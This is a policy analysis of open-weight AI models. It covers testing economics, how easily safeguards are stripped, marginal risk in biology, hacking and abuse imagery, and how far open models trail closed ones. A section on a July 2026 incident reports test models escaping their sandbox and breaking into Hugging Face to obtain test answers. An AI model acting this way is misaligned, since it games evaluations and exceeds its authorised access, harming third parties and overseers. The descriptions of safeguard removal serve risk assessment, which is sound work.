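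The British approach would be difficult to extend to general-purpose models. A tool built to produce abuse images has almost no lawful use outside testing and police work. A language model that can find flaws in software is useful both to criminals and to the people who fix those flaws, and both may hold the same file. A law based on a tool's purpose could cover someone who adapted the model for attacks, but not the original developer, whose release critics of open weights most want to control.

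### Irreversibility as a decision problem

If nobody can undo a release, there is a case for testing first even when the model is unlikely to be dangerous, because developers who wait can still publish later. Economists call the value of keeping that choice open "option value."

Suppose there is a 2% chance that publishing a model will cause 1,000 units of harm, with harms and benefits measured in the same units. A pre-release test would catch half of the dangerous models, and the developer would withhold those. The delay would reduce the benefits by 10 units.

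- Publishing at once has an expected cost of 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 units.
- Testing first has an expected cost of 0.02 × 0.5 × 1,000 + 10 = 20 units.

The two choices break even. More generally, testing is worthwhile when:

chance of harm × share of dangerous models caught × size of harm > cost of delay

If the harm were 2,000 units, the test would prevent 20 units of expected harm for the same 10 units of delay. If the developer could recall the model after only a tenth of the original harm had occurred, the test would prevent 1 unit. The developer would then do better to publish the model and watch for trouble, as companies often do with ordinary software.

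These numbers are invented, and most of the disagreement is about the real values. Mowshowitz's estimate for Kimi K3 happened to be about a 2% chance of a serious mistake, but he didn't estimate the damage. People who think the marginal risk is low would use a much smaller figure for the harm.

The example also assumes that the test never blocks a safe model. If it wrongly blocked 5% of safe models, and each would have brought 100 units of benefit, we would lose another 0.98 × 0.05 × 100 = 4.9 units on average, and testing would no longer break even. The loss would be smaller if the developer could correct the mistake and publish later.

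The calculation changes more if another developer will publish an equally capable model anyway. If that model is untested and arrives at about the same time, withholding the first one prevents nothing. The expected benefit of the test shrinks as a rival release becomes more likely:

| Chance of an equal rival release | Expected harm the test prevents | Cost of delay | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
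| 0% | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 50% | 5 | 10 | −5 |
| 80% | 2 | 10 | −8 |
| 100% | 0 | 10 | −10 |

The table probably understates the value of testing. If the rival model arrives months later, defenders may use the time to prevent some of the harm. If they could prevent 30% of it, the test would be worth 3 units even when a rival release was certain. A test could also show defenders which dangers to prepare for. If the rival model arrives at the same time, the public loses less from the delay because people can use that model instead, although the company that waited may lose customers.

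A single developer's caution does less good as the number of capable developers grows. If each of ten rivals independently has a 90% chance of holding back, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, which would cut the benefit of the test from 10 units to about 3.5. Developers who reason this way may all skip the test because they expect a rival to publish. A rule that bound all of them would restore the full 10 units, which helps explain why MacCarthy and Amodei want China to take part.

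## Whether safeguards can survive in a model anyone can modify

Nobody can recall a popular open-weight model, so it matters whether the model stays safe after people download it. Its only safeguards are those the developer built into the weights. Users can remove ordinary refusal training in minutes. Filtering the training data is the most durable alternative so far, but undoing it seems to take tens of dollars' worth of computing if the attacker has the right data.

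### Why refusal training is shallow

During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model picks up facts and skills from text, including some that could help a criminal. The developer then trains it on a much smaller set of examples to answer questions helpfully and refuse dangerous ones. Jain and colleagues argued in 2023 that this later training usually adds only a thin "wrapper" and leaves the underlying abilities intact. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, this finding led some researchers to try to keep models from ever learning dangerous abilities.

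A person who has the weights can remove a model's trained refusals by briefly fine-tuning it on examples in which it complies. Another method, called abliteration, suppresses the part of the model's internal computation that produces refusals. Neither method has to teach the model anything new. Some users may not need to change the weights. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, an evaluation of three open-weight models, points out that someone running a model locally can manipulate its prompts or internal state at much lower cost. Companies that run closed models also use separate programs to screen questions and answers, but the user of a local model can leave those out.

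### What removal takes

In May 2026 the Financial Times tested altered models with Alice, an AI safety group, according to *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), The Irish Times' reprint of the report. The newspaper used a free tool to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The altered model answered questions about poisons that the original had refused. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 answered a question about a chemical attack and wrote code for stealing credit card details.

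The tool's creator told the newspaper that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which others had downloaded 13 million times. He also said he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Google replied that abliteration was a known problem for all open models. The download figure is his own and isn't a count of people, but it suggests that most users of altered models don't have to alter one themselves. The test showed that the models would answer, but not that their answers were correct or useful.

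In a larger test, described in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test*, Adam Hadley's group Tech Against Terrorism sent 27 models requests that a terrorist might make. Two of the models were altered versions that anyone could download, and they complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Across all 27 models, 57% of responses were full refusals. Changing the stated reason for a request from causing harm to doing research raised compliance from 17% to 42%, so many of these safeguards were weak before anyone tampered with them.

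Removing safeguards was already cheap in 2023. Hadley cites an experiment from that year in which ten training examples and a few dollars were enough to remove the safeguards from a closed model that customers could fine-tune. In another, researchers spent less than $200 and used a single graphics card to cut a 70-billion-parameter open model's refusal rate to about 1%.

Careless tampering can damage a model's ability to reason, leaving it of little use to an attacker even if it never refuses. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) therefore counted an attack only if the tampered model kept at least 90% of its original score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. They tampered with 21 open-weight models in nine ways, trying 40 settings for each combination of model and method, and scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 according to how fully and convincingly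 the model complied.

Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. For the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models without special defences, the worst scores were between 0.86 and 0.90. These models were small, but in a preliminary trial a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 reached 0.93 after fine-tuning on 64 examples. Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened the safeguards, so a company could do this by accident while adapting a model to its own work.

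It is less clear how well removing safeguards works on the largest models. Hadley writes that removal gets harder as models grow and can make them perform worse. Researchers have removed refusals from Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, but when Hadley wrote in July there was no public evidence about its successor, Kimi K3. Larger models also have more capabilities for safeguards to hold back. In *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, the research group FAR.AI reports that the difference between a model with and without its safeguards often widens with size.

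### Training a model to resist tampering

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to make safeguards more durable by simulating attacks during training. Their method, called TAR, works like this:

1. The developer adds an ordinary safeguard, for example one that scrambles the model's internal handling of text about biological weapons.
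2. A simulated attacker fine-tunes the model for several steps to bring the lost ability back.
3. The training program measures how well the attack worked and adjusts the weights from before the attack so that it would work less well next time.
4. The program repeats this with other attacks, while also limiting the damage to the model's other abilities.

The training therefore tries to minimise:

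a × (average success of the simulated attacks) + b × (damage to other abilities)

The developer chooses a and b. Without the second term, the easiest solution would be to fill the model with random numbers, which would make it resistant to attacks but useless.

Tamirisa and colleagues tested the method against up to 26 attacks, many of which they had not used in training. They reported that it withstood hundreds of steps of fine-tuning, down from the 5,000 claimed in an earlier version of the paper. (Each step changes the model's weights slightly in response to a batch of examples.) In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Qi, Wei and colleagues repeated some of the original attacks on the published model, using the original code. They ran each attack five times with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples. Changing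 the seed was enough to make the defence fail. A second defence, RepNoise, failed in the same way, and in the worst runs the model became almost as harmful as one that had never had the defence.

An average result is therefore a poor guide to security. If an attack on a downloaded model has a 20% chance of working, ten independent attempts have an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of at least one success. Nobody can limit the number of attempts, just as nobody could stop Blaze from testing random strings on his own Clipper card until one passed.

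Hossain and colleagues later tested seven defences of this general kind on three models. None withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. TAR reduced the average score for harmful answers from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. The TAR model its developers published scored about 18% on the general test, compared with 45% for the original model, although 8 points of that drop came from answers in the wrong format.

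Some of the defences did better against a deliberately weak attack, with at most 64 steps and harmful examples making up only 2% of the data. Once carefully tuned, a defence called Booster cut the harmfulness score of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07. Defences like this might help a company whose fine-tuning data contain a few bad examples, but they wouldn't stop someone who wants to remove the safeguards. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Yadav and Smith, 2026) also found that simple attacks work against such defences.

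### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

If a model never learned something, an attacker has to teach the model that knowledge instead of just recovering it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by filtering biology that might be relevant to weapons out of the training data. They searched every training document for words on a list drawn from 24,453 biology documents. Documents with fewer than two of these words went into the training data. The strictest filter removed all the others, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In a milder version, a small classifier checked some of those documents, and the ones it classified as harmless were put back. The filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training a model.

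The researchers then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on filtered data and others on everything. On the harder of two biology tests, the filtered models did no better than chance, and they showed no visible loss of general ability. The researchers next fine-tuned them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. They report that the filtered models resisted this training, and that filtering was more than ten times as durable as earlier defences. Fine-tuning on harmless text did not give the models the missing knowledge either.

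The attack was still cheap. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, treat those 10,000 steps as about what it takes to recover the lost performance. The four fine-tuning runs together took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips:

17 hours × 2 chips ÷ 4 runs = 8.5 chip-hours per run

A run costs $50 if its time is rounded up to 10 hours and billed at $5 an hour. If each run had taken the full 17 hours, it would have cost only $170.

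O'Brien and colleagues accept that the computing is cheap but think good data may be the main obstacle. The documents they used came from a project that had spent more than $200,000 on its datasets and test questions, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to collect. That difficulty might stop an individual with little training in biology. But a skilled group would have to do the work only once, because it could publish the altered model for everyone else.

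Maiwald and colleagues studied protein language models, a field in which the data are mostly public. These models learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins, and biologists use them to predict how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers of some well-known biological models have left viral data out of training as a precaution. The researchers trained models of up to 3 billion parameters on data with and without viral proteins. Filtering made the models, especially the larger ones, worse at predicting viral proteins but barely affected their predictions for other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored almost all the lost performance, at a cost of $47 to $79 for the largest model.

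The cost rose with model size, so it might become a real obstacle for much larger models. The researchers measured how well the models made predictions, which is only indirectly related to how much they could help someone cause harm. They conclude that filtering alone is not a robust safeguard, and that controlling access to the models or to the data needed to retrain them may also be necessary.

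Several researchers have tried to improve on filtering whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data. In a 1.8-billion-parameter model, an attacker needed 13 times as much text to undo this as to undo unlearning, a method that tries to erase knowledge after training. Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained a small model on Wikipedia so that its knowledge of biology collected in certain parameters, which they then removed. Relearning the subject took 350 steps, the same as after strict filtering, but with this method one training run can produce both a full model for trusted users and a reduced one for the public.

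Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, published in November, went further and trained their models to be bad at a subject. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and first filtered out the most medical documents. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. They then measured how much medical text an attacker would need to make each model as good at predicting such text as an unfiltered model:

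| Parameters | Filtering alone (million tokens) | Filtering and suppression (million tokens) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.39 | 3 times |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.47 | 4 times |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 1.58 | 14 times |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 2.09 | 20 times |

The advantage grew quickly with model size, and if that continued, suppression might make a large model expensive to alter. But all these models were tiny by current standards, and 2.09 million tokens is only about as much text as 15 long books. Every method failed within the amount of fine-tuning Glarou and Jaggi tried.

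In Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, filtering alone failed after 100,000 tokens, while the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted 305 million, but the two papers used different tests. Glarou and Jaggi measured when a filtered model could predict medical prose as well as an unfiltered one, and much of that prose resembles the biology text already in the filtered model's training data. *Deep Ignorance* tested models on specific facts, which are probably harder to learn from related text. A developer could therefore make a filter look strong or weak by choosing the test.

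### What filtering can't remove

A user can give a model the missing knowledge without training it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers and gave the models the relevant abstract with each one. The filtered models did well. Circuit breaking, a further safeguard that disrupts a model's internal handling of a subject, stopped them from using the abstracts. But no model withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned it and supplied the documents.

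O'Brien and colleagues note that anyone who can find such documents by searching could read them without a model, so the model might add little. That is reassuring if the danger lies in one obscure fact, but less so if the user needs help understanding and combining many papers, because a filtered model can still reason.

Filtering works best when the dangerous knowledge is in a small number of documents that a program can recognise, and knowledge about pathogens comes fairly close to this. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering is much less useful against general tendencies, such as willingness to write abuse or comply with harmful requests, because these don't require precise facts. Some models trained on smaller amounts of toxic text were easier to manipulate. Kawin Ethayarajh, who studies AI at the University of Chicago, told the Financial Times that a model trained without harmful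 data might be too "naive" to detect misuse.

Filtering is poorly suited to preventing hacking. To find a flaw in a program, a model has to understand how the program works, and it learns that from the same code, manuals and bug reports that teach it to write and repair software. A filter could remove collections of ready-made attacks, but a model that is good at programming could probably work out much of what was missing. Removing enough to prevent this would also make the model worse at the work most businesses want it for. When Glarou and Jaggi used filtering and suppression together to remove medical knowledge, the model also lost some knowledge of biology, the closest subject they wanted to keep, though the loss in medicine was about seven times as large. Programming and hacking overlap much more than medicine and biology do. Filtering is therefore least useful against the danger that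 worried Mowshowitz most in the short run, an open model that can find software flaws as well as Mythos can.

### What a developer could promise

Qi and colleagues suggest that developers make limited claims, as the makers of safes do. A safe with a TL-15 rating can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating doesn't cover other tools or longer attacks. A developer could state that its staff removed a model's refusals, fine-tuned it on certain data at a certain cost, and measured what it could do. It could not honestly promise that every copy will refuse dangerous requests, or that a model trained on filtered data will continue to lack the knowledge that was filtered out.

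Few developers seem to publish tests in which they remove their own models' safeguards. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) found no sign in public documents that developers of open-weight models were thoroughly testing them without safeguards. OpenAI came close in August 2025, when it fine-tuned its gpt-oss models to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, to estimate the worst that others could do with them. Hadley wrote in July 2026 that he knew of no major open-weight release whose developer had published an attempt to strip its safeguards. He thinks a competent team could find out in a few weeks whether the safeguards can be removed, and he wants developers to try before every release of an advanced model. If the safeguards come off and the model is very capable, he suggests a controlled release or none at all.

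A regulator could require such a test and set the budget for the attack. For refusal training, results so far suggest that the budget hardly matters, so the regulator should judge the model as if it had no safeguards. For filtering, the regulator could accept a claim about one narrow subject, for example that a group with $10,000 and only public data failed to restore the model's knowledge of certain pathogens. The test would have to let attackers supply documents and combine methods, since the models in *Deep Ignorance* failed against attacks that did both.

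Any such rating would also go out of date, because chips get cheaper and someone may publish the missing data. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that once attackers have AI that can do the engineering for them, these safeguards can do little more than raise the cost of an attack. The buyer of a safe can replace it when burglars get better tools, but a developer can't replace the copies of a model that people have already downloaded. A regulator would therefore have to set the budget high enough to allow for what attackers will be able to afford in later years.

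## How much open weights add to attack and to defence

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model and removes its safeguards can use all its capabilities. How much harm that adds depends on what the same person could already do with a search engine, older software or another model. So far, the evidence of added harm is strongest for fake sexual images, growing for hacking, and too limited to settle the question for biological weapons. Open models have also helped defenders, although the best-known example is a single incident.

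### Marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, introduced marginal risk to this debate. They compare open models with closed ones and with older technologies, such as web search. To estimate marginal risk, an analyst works through six steps. One of their own examples was fake sexual images of real people:

1. **Threat.** Say what the misuse is, who would do it and with what resources. Here, individuals and online groups make sexual images of people they know or of public figures.
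2. **Existing risk.** Find out how much of this happens without open models. People had long used Photoshop, and users of one Telegram bot had made more than 100,000 such images of women with older techniques.
3. **Existing defences.** Social networks can take the images down, and a non-profit group coordinates removals across sites.
4. **Evidence of added risk.** A user can fine-tune an open image generator on photographs of one person. Once someone shares the result, people with no technical skill can use it.
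5. **Ease of new defences.** Image generators can run on a phone or laptop, so nobody can realistically stop them spreading. Sites can still remove versions that someone has made for this purpose.
6. **Uncertainty and assumptions.** State what the conclusion depends on. Even if later models had lasting safeguards, people would go on misusing the earlier ones.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models add considerable risk in this case, but not in automated searches for software flaws. Attackers already had free tools for finding flaws, defenders could use the same models, and the researchers knew of no criminals who had successfully used an open model this way. But they assumed that defenders would continue to have better access than attackers to the best tools.

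They also graded seven earlier studies, on dangers from phishing to biological weapons, and found six of them incomplete. An incomplete study's conclusions about the danger may still be right, but the study can't show on its own that open models made the danger worse.

### Many small steps

A new open model may look dangerous compared with a search engine but harmless compared with the open model that came out a month earlier. Suppose each release makes attackers 10% more effective than the one before. No single release would look alarming, but after twelve of them attackers would be 1.1^12, or about 3.1, times as effective as they were at the start.

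The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario and says that companies or regulators must first decide how much total risk they will tolerate. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls comparing each open release with the last one a "slippery slope". It adds that a closed model is a poor baseline because its developer can withdraw it quickly if it proves dangerous.

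The comparison also uses only the tools that exist on the day of release, but people will go on fine-tuning the model and connecting it to better software for years. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that a comparison at release can't settle how much harm will follow, but would still use one to decide how much testing a model needs. Models above the closed frontier would get the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while models well below it would get lighter treatment. This approach has the same weakness. Because the frontier keeps rising, a model that counts as "well below" it next year could be more dangerous than one that needed an audit this year.

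A government could use a fixed limit on total danger to decide when to worry, but it still needs to know the marginal risk to judge whether blocking a particular release would prevent any harm.

### Biology

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 in July 2026. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the test gives little evidence of whether they would help anyone make a weapon.

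OpenAI had tried to measure ability directly before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) played the part of an attacker with technical expertise, good data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They first rewarded the larger model for complying with dangerous requests until it almost never refused. For biology, they trained it further to use a web browser and gave it specialist datasets. They also used another model, o3, to plant errors in laboratory instructions, and trained gpt-oss to find them.

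OpenAI compared its altered gpt-oss with three open models (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with a version of its closed model o3 that did not refuse requests. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the rest. It was generally slightly ahead of the open models. In tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above a DeepSeek model with a browser. It was worse than human experts at finding faults in laboratory procedures.

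OpenAI rates a model's biology capability as "High" if the model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The company's safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss stayed below that threshold even after this training, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). On most of the tests, at least one other open model already matched or came close to gpt-oss's score from before the training, and OpenAI published the weights.

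The comparisons were biased in both directions. The researchers did not retrain the rival open models for harm, which made gpt-oss look further ahead than it was. Using a version of o3 without refusals had the opposite effect, because it assumed that attackers could get past all of a closed model's safeguards. Wallace and colleagues also warned that a series of open releases could raise capability to a dangerous level even if no single release was a clear jump. Critics of marginal risk make the same objection.

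Open models have improved a great deal since then. A month before the gpt-oss release, OpenAI decided to treat its closed ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. CAISI rates the open model GLM-5.2 as equal in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which came out five months after ChatGPT Agent. If GLM-5.2 is as capable in biology as it is overall, an open model has probably crossed OpenAI's threshold by now. This is an inference from general scores, and repeating the gpt-oss experiment on a leading Chinese model would provide much better evidence.

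Even that experiment would not measure marginal risk directly. Researchers would have to give one group a model and another only the internet, then compare how far each got. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from early 2024 that found language models did not significantly improve access to the information needed for a biological attack. The models in those studies are now long out of date. The studies also looked only at information, and the laboratory work may be the harder part of making a weapon.

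### Hacking

There are many more measurements for hacking. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, after delaying it two weeks for extra safety tests. The security firm Irregular found that the model completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an open model, and refused none of the offensive tasks. OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical assessment, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

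Anthropic's own tests put GLM-5.3 much closer to the best closed models. It produced working attacks on software flaws in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos, which Anthropic restricts for fear of misuse. Open models may have more trouble sustaining a long attack than carrying out its individual steps. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) saw a similar pattern in GLM-5.2, which trailed closed models by more on simulated networks than on short tasks. AISI treats this as weaker evidence in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* because it used only a few simulated networks.

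AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together in July, just before Moonshot published the weights. The first two rows below come from ExploitBench, in which a model must turn 41 known flaws in the code that runs scripts in the Chrome browser into attacks. The other two rows come from a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to break into.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | Leading closed American models |
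|---|---|---|
| Overall score on ExploitBench | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws turned into the ability to run any code on the target | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average progress through the network attack | Step 17 of 32 | Step 28.5 of 32 |
| Network attacks completed in ten attempts | 1 | 6 and 7 for the two best |

The 76% average comes from The Decoder, and the other figures come from UK AISI / CAISI (2026). GLM-5.2, published a month before Kimi K3, scored 24% on ExploitBench and reached step 11 of the network attack. CAISI had measured its score at 21% on the same benchmark two weeks earlier, so a gap of two or three points between models means little.

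The testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once someone gave it a way in. The simulated network had no staff trying to stop the model and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI estimated that one full attempt with GLM-5.2 cost about $46, compared with about $85 for similar closed models. At that price, an attacker searching public code for flaws could afford to fail often, but on a live system every failed attempt is another chance for someone to notice.

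A year earlier, OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss better at hacking had barely helped. None of the models in that study, including o3, completed any of five simulated networks without hints. Kimi K3 faced a different network, but models have clearly improved since then.

The table compares the models' raw abilities, because the testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, which a criminal would normally have to get past. Kimi K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack, so even a much weaker open model could be a real gain for someone Anthropic or OpenAI would block. The marginal risk is therefore larger than the scores suggest from criminals who can't get around a closed model's filters, and smaller from those who can.

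Documented criminal use is scarce. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), a GuidePoint Security consultant described hackers on Russian-language forums discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help with attacks. The article adds that many of the AI-made attack programs researchers had found in use weren't very good. The forum discussions show that criminals are interested, but not how many attacks succeeded because of the model.

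Attacks that use open models are hard to count. When a criminal runs a model on their own computer, nobody else has a log of it, and the victim may see only the commands the model sent. Developers of closed models can publish the misuse they find, so published cases will tend to involve closed models even if criminals prefer open ones. The shortage of published cases involving open models is therefore weak evidence that such attacks are rare.

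### Abuse images

Fake sexual images are easier to count than hacking tools because offenders share them. The Internet Watch Foundation counted about 376 child abuse images made with AI a month in 2025, and 1,052 a month in the first half of 2026. But an image doesn't usually show which model made it, so the counts can't be split between open and closed models.

The stronger evidence against open models is that offenders fine-tune them on images of particular victims, which the developer of a closed image generator can refuse to allow. Kapoor and colleagues found several incidents in which people used open models to make sexual images of others without their consent.

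Another open image generator may add very little risk, because offenders already have Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its many descendants and will keep them. Blocking the next release would prevent new harm mainly if that model could do something the old ones can't, such as make convincing video. Open image models as a group have caused serious harm, but restricting future ones would undo little of it. Targeting the specially adapted versions, as Britain has done, therefore makes more sense.

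### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could turn software flaws into working attacks. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, and OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse such work. They used a previously unknown flaw to escape the test environment and reach the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them.

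The attackers got in through a malicious dataset, which made one of Hugging Face's servers run their code. They then collected passwords and access keys and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the attackers reached some internal datasets and credentials. The company found no sign that they had tampered with the public models on its site.

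Hugging Face detected the intrusion through its own monitoring, which uses language models to sort through security alerts. The company then had to work out what the attackers had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried closed models, which Fortune (2026) identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The analysis required submitting large numbers of real attack commands, and the models' safeguards blocked many of the requests. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own servers, so the stolen credentials in the log did not have to leave the company. It finished the analysis in hours and says such work would usually take days.

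This episode is good evidence that safeguards on closed models can hinder defenders when they most need the models. It also weakens the assumption that defenders will have better access to the best tools, because OpenAI's attacking agents had fewer restrictions than the models Hugging Face could get from Anthropic. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, calls the episode the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure.

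Accounts of what GLM-5.2 did vary. In its disclosure, Hugging Face credits the model with analysing the log. Yacine Jernite, the company's head of machine learning, told CNBC that it had helped contain the attack very quickly. The strongest claim is Mint's headline, *OpenAI couldn't stop its own rogue AI. A Chinese model did*. OpenAI acknowledges that Hugging Face had already stopped the intrusion and begun its analysis with open models by the time the two companies made contact. The safest reading is that GLM-5.2 helped people understand the attack and probably helped them clean up faster. Nobody measured how long the work would have taken without it, and the main source is Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models.

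A closed model could have done the same job if its developer had approved Hugging Face in advance. OpenAI brought Hugging Face into its trusted access programme afterwards, according to ITPro's *An 'unprecedented cyber incident'*. Programmes like this let a developer loosen safeguards for customers it has checked. They suit a well-known company that applies before it needs help, but a small firm probably won't have applied before it discovers a break-in. The firm would also have to send its attacker's data, and perhaps its own passwords, to an outside company. However, most small firms don't have the servers or staff to run a large model themselves, so open weights would help them mainly through a security company.

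The attackers were closed models, so the break-in isn't evidence of how much open models add to attacks, although Lawfare expects open models to be capable of this kind of hacking before long. The break-in does complicate a ban on Chinese models. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, presents it as a case in which an American company needed Chinese technology to deal with an American model. Under a ban, Hugging Face would have had to use an American open model instead, and nobody has tested whether one would have been good enough. Hugging Face advised other companies to choose a capable model and have it ready on their own machines before an attack, and said it was not arguing against safeguards on closed models.

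### Research, privacy and continuity

Researchers need the weights to study a model's internal workings, and some need a model without safety filters. Kapoor and colleagues mention a project that simulated human behaviour, including abusive speech, which most closed models would suppress. With the weights, other scientists can also repeat an experiment years later, whereas the developer of a closed model may retire the version the original study used. AISI, which warns about the misuse of open models, relies on open weights for some of its safety research. But for many questions, such as where a model's biases come from, scientists also need the training data.

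Privacy matters most to organisations that can't send their records elsewhere, such as hospitals and banks. Any open model good enough for the task will meet their need for privacy, so restricting only the most capable models would harm them less than a general ban.

An organisation that has a model's weights also knows that the model will still be available next year and will behave the same way. Customers of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 did not have that assurance in June 2026. But an organisation that runs its own copy has to find and fix the model's faults without much help.

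Kapoor and colleagues admit that their framework gives no way to weigh these benefits against the added risk. Such a method would be hard to devise because the two are rarely measured in the same units. A hospital can estimate what it saves by running a model itself, but nobody knows how much to subtract for a small increase in the chance of an epidemic.

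## How long a restriction would delay access

A restriction on open weights could be useful even if it only delayed access to a dangerous ability, as the export controls of the 1990s delayed the spread of strong encryption. The length of the delay depends on how quickly open models catch up with closed ones and on who is still publishing open models. On current figures, an American ban alone would cause almost no delay, while one that China joined might delay access by about a year.

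### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers usually measure the gap between open and closed models by taking a score that an open model has just reached and finding when a closed model first reached it. OpenAI's closed o1-preview came out on September 12, 2024, and DeepSeek's open R1 matched several of its scores 4.3 months later, on January 20, 2025. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, repeats this calculation for 17 benchmarks (standard tests) and about 110 score levels.

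The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and has a separate index for hacking. Its *Open-weight models* lists its estimates of the gap. AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks and also tested the models on simulated networks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* covers a study by Lyptus Research, which used 291 hacking tasks and measured difficulty by how long a person would need.

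| Source | Ability tested | How far open models trail |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | General, public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | General, private tests | 8–10 months |
| Lyptus Research | Hacking | 5.7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
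| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly, from photographs | 7 months |

The sources disagree about whether the gap is growing. AISI found that the gap in hacking had narrowed from the 6–10 months it had been through most of 2025. Epoch's general estimate rose from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026, and the LessWrong post finds that the gap has grown since R1. In November, Tom's Hardware reported that the gap could reach nine months because of tighter chip rules and better defences against distillation (*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*).

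The gap between open and closed models is almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones, probably because some developers train on public questions, deliberately or by accident. According to the post, open models may be even further behind on real work, since the big closed developers have more business customers to learn from. But private tests can also overstate the gap. To keep the questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and faults in a host's set-up can lower the scores.

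The delay also differs too much between skills for a single number of months to describe it. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding known software flaws, slightly above the 83.8% of Anthropic's closed Mythos 5. An organisation worried about attackers finding its flaws would therefore have had no lead time. GLM-5.3 was well behind on ExploitBench, which requires working attacks, scoring 54.4% to Mythos 5's 78.0%.

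All these estimates look backwards. They tell us how old the closed models are that open ones have now matched, but a government considering a ban wants to know when open models will match today's best. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. Epoch's figures suggest that the wait could be longer than the measured lag. Open models trailed by an average of 8 points on its index, and the best models have improved by 14 points a year since late 2024. At that pace, closing the gap would take:

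8 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 7 months

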